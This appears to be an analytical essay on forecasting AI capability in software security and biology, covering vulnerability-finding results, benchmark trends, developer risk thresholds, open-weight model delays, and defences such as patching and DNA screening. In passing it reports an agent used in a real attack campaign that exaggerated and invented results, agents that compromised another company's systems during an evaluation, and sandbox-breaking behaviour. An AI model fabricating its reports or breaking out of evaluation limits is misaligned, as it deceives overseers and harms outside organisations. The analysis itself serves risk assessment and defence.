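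For a more realistic test, Fort ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scanner produced hundreds of findings. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with coding assistants and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All the experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in API fees. Separately, Fort claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that his company's main system found three FreeBSD vulnerabilities that remained after Anthropic finished its own search.

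These results make it hard to argue that finding serious flaws requires a model like Mythos Preview, but they don't show that small models would find as many. Fort admits that his simple scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's own finds in OpenSSL, and a handful of FreeBSD bugs is far fewer than 271 in Firefox. The newsletter Resilient Cyber also reports that, in a test by the security company Semgrep, finding flaws was orders of magnitude harder for open models than verifying a known one.

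Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter. AISLE's record supports the first claim. The second is plausible but rests largely on what Glasswing partners say, and the severity ratings in Anthropic's ledger give little reason to trust the model's judgement.

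### Why Mythos Preview found so little in curl

Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in the code, but *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Garrity counts three, because the fourth was a real bug with no effect on security. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

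One real vulnerability in five reports seems to contradict the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. But the same model can produce both results. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, and that a model flags 90% of the vulnerable ones and 0.1% of the sound ones:

| | Vulnerable functions | Real findings | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-audited program | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
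| Heavily audited program | 2 | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

When a program has few flaws left to find, most of what a model flags may be wrong, even if the model is just as skilled as it was on a program with more flaws. False positive rates from different programs are therefore weak evidence of which model is better, and any one model's rate should rise as maintainers fix more of the flaws.

Epoch AI infers from curl that earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later curl release fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, which people discovered in a community effort after the Mythos result. One had been in the code for 25 years, so the earlier tools and Mythos Preview must all have missed it. A single search evidently doesn't show how many flaws a program contains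 or how many a model could find with more attempts.

Another AI scanner was more accurate, but its findings were of little use to curl. Stenberg writes that 41 of its 45 findings (91%) identified real problems, but that most were trivial and concerned situations no user had ever run into. Eleven findings had yet to be addressed when he wrote, and he suggested that curl might stop taking part if the findings continued to be so trivial.

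### A fixed-budget test

To test whether newer models are better at finding vulnerabilities or just have more money spent on them, researchers could give an older and a newer model the same budget to search the same version of the same programs. If the versions differed, the easy flaws found by the first model might already be fixed in the code given to the second. The code should also be more recent than either model's training data, which might otherwise include the repairs. Security experts would then check every finding without knowing which model produced it. The budget should include the experts' time, because a model that produces more false alarms takes up more of it.

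Suppose an older and a newer model each get $10,000 to search the same program. The older model finds 40 real vulnerabilities and the newer one finds 60, or 1.5 times as many on the same budget. If 30 were found by both, the overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total. The newer model found three quarters of the older model's 40. If it also found three quarters of all the vulnerabilities in the program, there are 60 / 0.75 = 80, and the older model found half of them.

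This would put field results on the same scale as benchmark scores. A rise from 50% to 75% is a gain of 1.10 in log-odds, which researchers could compare with the models' difference in general capability. But the estimate of 80 flaws is probably too low, because both models tend to find the same easy ones. Researchers could check the estimate by planting some flaws in the code, as long as these resemble real ones.

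Researchers should also repeat the test with different budgets. If the older model needed $40,000 to find as many flaws as the newer one finds for $10,000, the improvement would be worth a fourfold increase in spending. Researchers could compare that factor directly with the growth in F. The FreeBSD scan by Fort comes close to such a test because it covered a whole codebase at a known cost, but the comparison still needs a run of Mythos Preview on the same code with the same budget.

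### Why benchmarks and field results diverge

Most security benchmarks measure exploit development, as the makeup of the Cyber-ECI shows, while programmes that test real software mainly count the vulnerabilities they find. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Mythos Preview could therefore be seven months ahead of the benchmark trend without being as far ahead at finding vulnerabilities.

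Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are complementary skills. If a model can write a working exploit for a flaw, the flaw is almost certainly real, and a reviewer doesn't have to spend hours confirming it. Exploits can also show that several minor bugs add up to a serious one, as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both observed with Mythos Preview.

Known flaws are also easier to work on than unknown ones. CyberGym and ExploitGym point the model to a flaw, but someone searching an unfamiliar program doesn't know whether a given file contains one. In a large codebase, even a low false-alarm rate produces hundreds of false alarms. Flaws in real programs also become harder to find as maintainers fix the obvious ones, whereas a benchmark stays the same for every model, so counts of new finds could fall while models continue to improve.

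Field results can also match benchmark results. Models undergoing security tests in 2026 broke into real organisations' systems, in at least one case through previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The largest difference is that a computer scores most benchmarks in minutes, while real findings have to wait for people to review them. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's open-source findings, but according to the dashboard, only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step. In its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic also commits to seek agreement with maintainers on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

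Repairs take even longer. Between 22 May and 2 November, recorded patches rose by 532, or about 23 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, even with no new reports. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are wrong and some fixes go unrecorded.

Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. Anthropic says this is largely because companies repair their own programs, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, who first have to receive and understand someone else's report.

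## What the rates imply for the timing of risk

Growth rates matter for safety mainly because they might help people estimate when a dangerous skill will arrive. An argument from a trend in scores to the date of a risk needs five premises:

- Skill in the domain follows general capability.
- The trend in general capability will continue.
- A given score corresponds to a real ability to cause harm.
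- That ability reaches people who would misuse it.
- Defences do not adapt first.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about a third. But a false premise usually changes the date of the harm rather than preventing it. If general capability grew at half the expected pace, for instance, it would still reach the same level in twice the time. Some false premises would mean the harm comes sooner, because attackers who can succeed with older models do not have to wait for more capable ones.

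### Extending the trend

Security capability tracks general capability closely enough to estimate roughly when models will reach a given level. A sixteenfold increase in the length of tasks models can complete requires four doublings, which take about 17 months at the software rate of 4.2 months per doubling, 19 months at AISI's security rate of 4.7, and 23 months at the Lyptus rate of 5.7. Using the software rate to predict security progress would therefore give a date two to six months too early. However, all three rates predate Mythos Preview, and the tests behind them are too short to measure the models released since.

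The same exercise gives a much less precise answer in biology. The best VCT score SecureBio reported rose by 0.33 in log-odds in the year from o3 to GPT-5.5. Going from GPT-5.5's 52% to 75% would require a further gain of 1.02, which would take about three years at that pace. The 0.33 gain has a standard error of up to 0.16, which widens the estimate to between two and six years. The general trend cannot narrow this range, because the VCT's slope is unknown.

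Extrapolating the trend in general capability is risky for both domains. In early 2024, a forecast based on the ECI's old pace of 8 points a year would have put the next 30 points almost four years away, but at the pace that followed, they take two. The next change could be a slowdown, and developers may cause it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents compromised another company's systems during a security evaluation, and held back some larger training runs for longer. A pause of a few weeks barely affects an annual trend, but a long pause across the industry would slow it, and forecasters cannot predict one from past scores.

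### From a score to a real ability

The evidence that scores correspond to real abilities is much stronger in security. In an expert-led assessment, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI reported these results itself, but the flaws are in other organisations' software, whose maintainers can check any that OpenAI reports to them.

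Security tests are weakest at showing whether a model can attack an organisation that is watching for intruders. Real attacks provide some evidence, and it complicates the use of benchmark scores to estimate when risks will arise. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. It also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

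The campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which let attackers cause harm with models far less capable than Astra. A forecast of when models will defeat hardened targets would have missed this harm.

In biology, the weakest point is the step from good advice to a finished product. The one large laboratory trial used models from 2025 and did not establish how much they helped. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from written plans. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. For a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission made with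 any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The estimated time saved almost doubled, while feasibility remained low. A forecaster who extrapolated time saved would expect danger much sooner than one who extrapolated feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model misjudged how novel its ideas were and which technical details mattered. A test with known answers may not reveal either problem.

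### Where developers drew their lines

Developers set capability thresholds and apply stricter safeguards once a model reaches one, or once they cannot rule out that it has. The security definitions below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Decision | What the level covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds stricter biology protections to Claude Opus 4 | help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons |
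| July 2025 | OpenAI declares High in biology | meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| February 2026 | OpenAI declares High in security | automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations |
| September 2026 | OpenAI declares Critical in security | developing exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
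| 2026 | Anthropic judges CB-1 reached and CB-2 not | CB-1: known biological and chemical weapons; CB-2: novel ones |

The High thresholds in biology and security require different things, so this order doesn't show that models became dangerous in biology first and that security then overtook it. A model reaches High in biology by helping a person with a basic technical background more than the tools available in 2021 would. High in security requires automation, so a model that only gives an intruder good advice doesn't reach it.

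The Critical levels differ even more. To reach Critical in biology, a model must either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the full cycle of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. In security, the model's whole task takes place on computers. OpenAI went from High to Critical in security within seven months and has announced no such step in biology, but this could be because the biology threshold is harder to reach.

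The same dates could arise even if neither domain led the other. Suppose both domains track the ECI exactly, and OpenAI's thresholds happen to be 149 points for High in biology, 157 for High in security and 165 for Critical in security. If the frontier rose 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would cross these thresholds in July 2025, February 2026 and September 2026. If the threshold for Critical in biology were 190, the frontier would reach it in mid-2028 with no lag in biology.

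When a developer declares that a model has reached a threshold also depends on how cautious the developer is and how long testing takes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in security, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had. Anthropic also applied its protections for Opus 4 as a precaution. A developer that acts on suspicion will declare a threshold earlier than one that waits for proof, even if their models are identical.

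The definitions are not entirely stable either. After the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI described High in security as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is a lower bar than automating a whole attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes from the previous report, so judgements from before and after August 2026 may not use the same threshold. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have met that threshold.

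### What forecasters expected

Experts can also forecast these dates directly. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants expected that a model would first match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so most forecasts were more than five years too late.

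Much of this error probably came from misjudging what existing models could do. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, outscored 89% of individual virologists on questions in their own fields. Matching the best team is harder, but a forecaster who knew o1's result would hardly have expected it to take more than five years. Better information about current models might therefore have improved these forecasts more than a better estimate of the growth rate.

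The median expert in the survey also estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if models matched the top team on the VCT. If these chances stayed the same every year, they would amount to about 3% and 14% over a decade.

The condition has since been met, but the experts' estimate did not necessarily rise to 1.5%. The group that Parry and colleagues surveyed after o3's release also started from 0.3%, then lowered its estimate after seeing the laboratory trial's result. Perhaps the experts in the first survey expected a model with such a high VCT score to be far more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. The groups also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

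Security forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to complete Zero Energy, but one did. Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, but after about five months OpenAI began releasing Astra, which did much better on ExploitBench. In late 2025, OpenAI took the more cautious approach of planning without a date, preparing as though each new model could reach High in security. It first treated a model as High the following February.

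Forecasters thus underestimated how high models would score but overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial with a model's help. These are only a few forecasts, but they give a reason to expect high scores sooner than experts predict without also expecting harm sooner.

### When an ability reaches people who would misuse it

The most capable models are usually closed, so their developers control who can use which abilities. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2, the widely available version, blocks exploit generation and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. People who can't get past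 the blocks therefore don't gain access to the newest model's most dangerous skills when it is released.

Some people get past such safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, the share of requests refused rose from 59% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% with Astra, but a determined attacker can keep trying until someone notices.

In biology, it is especially unclear who would misuse a model and what help they would need. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. If the likely users are scientists, uplift trials with novices tested the wrong people, and the low completion rates are less reassuring.

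Open-weight models remove the developer's control altogether. Users can run them privately and train away their refusals, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic could disable two of its models for everyone at short notice when the US government required licences for foreign access to them in June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

The open-weight delay is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI.

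| Measure | Open-weight models tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | up to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| ECI | since January 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI security tests | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI security tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber-ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity is shrinking, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range. On Epoch's indices, open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. AISI cautions that its result does not extend to other capabilities, so it cannot be used to estimate the lag in biology. The lag in biology may be small, since GLM-5.2's VCT score is close to GPT-5.5's, though the two models took different editions of the test.

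A delay in months can also be misleading just after a large jump in closed-model capability. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are four months and 8 points behind on the ECI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right, because the delay is measured from the date a closed model first matched today's open-weight model. When a much stronger closed model appears, the gap in points widens at once, but the measured delay does not change. The wait for an open-weight model to match the newest closed one can therefore be longer than the measured delay.

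An early jump at the frontier can cancel this delay completely:

months before trend = months ahead − open-weight delay

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the security trend when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. On trend, the best closed models would not have reached its level of skill until November. If open-weight models trail the frontier by five months, anyone could download a model that matches Mythos Preview in September, two months before that date.

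The result is sensitive to both numbers. The table shows it for the middle and both ends of Epoch's interval for Mythos Preview's lead. A negative value means open-weight models reach the level after the date the trend predicts for the frontier.

| Months ahead of trend | 4-month delay | 5-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The example assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, that an equal index score means an equal ability to attack, and that companies keep releasing the weights of their best models. It also assumes that a delay measured during steady progress applies to a jump, which is the most doubtful of these assumptions. AISI says its figure of 4 to 7 months for this delay cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps of April 2026.

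So far, a five-month delay looks too short for Mythos Preview. In mid-October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, and its score matched those of the leading closed models 6 to 7 months earlier. If Epoch counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the comparison is with the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. By mid-October, more than six months had passed since Mythos Preview was announced, so an open-weight match would come less than a month before the trend date, if not on or after it.

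Developers can shorten the delay in one domain by training models on that domain's tasks. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It reported a CyberGym score of 84.5%, above those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is self-reported and comes from a benchmark that barely separates the best models, so it does not contradict Epoch's longer delay.

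Anyone can download Kimi K3, but with 2.8 trillion parameters it is far too large to run on a home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year. An attacker who can rent servers therefore gets a given ability months before one who needs to keep everything on a personal machine.

### Patching software and preparing for outbreaks

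In security, maintainers who get a model before attackers do can fix the flaws it finds before anyone exploits them, and the open-weight delay gives them time for this. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win decisively, after years in which security teams could only make attacks more expensive.

Later results from Firefox partly support this. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted by Help Net Security, says each round of searching has left fewer and subtler bugs. He also says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. Fixing the flaws that one model can find does not make software safe from the next, so defenders need early access to each new generation.

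Using a model well also takes practice. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement to more capable models and to the team's better methods for steering them and filtering out false findings. Smaller projects may get the same model but lack those methods.

A repair can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Users remain vulnerable until they install the update, and models have made it much easier to attack them during this period. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches, and took full control of the system with 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows. Open-weight models can do this too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

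Defenders have to patch a known flaw before an attacker can use the patch to build an exploit. They have days or weeks to do so, and many organisations are too slow today, since attackers still get in through unpatched systems. A model that arrives seven months early can exploit many flaws that a planned improvement in updating would have closed.

A new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute than a software patch, and an infection can keep spreading in the meantime. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that defence should rest on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses, because AI cannot yet invent entirely new ones. It also points out that making a virus requires vital supplies, which gives governments a way to intervene that they lack in software.

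Experts think such measures could prevent most of the added risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate of the probability of an epidemic in 2028 was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if frontier models were also closed, companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier weaken the protection that comes from keeping frontier models closed, so more depends on screening.

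The exact date when a model crosses a capability threshold matters less for outbreak preparation than for software patching. Screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance and vaccine production are useful against natural outbreaks and against attackers, whichever model they use. These defenses take years to build, so a seven-month forecast error makes little difference to when work should start. Waiting until a model has crossed the threshold could leave too little time, however slowly biology scores are rising.
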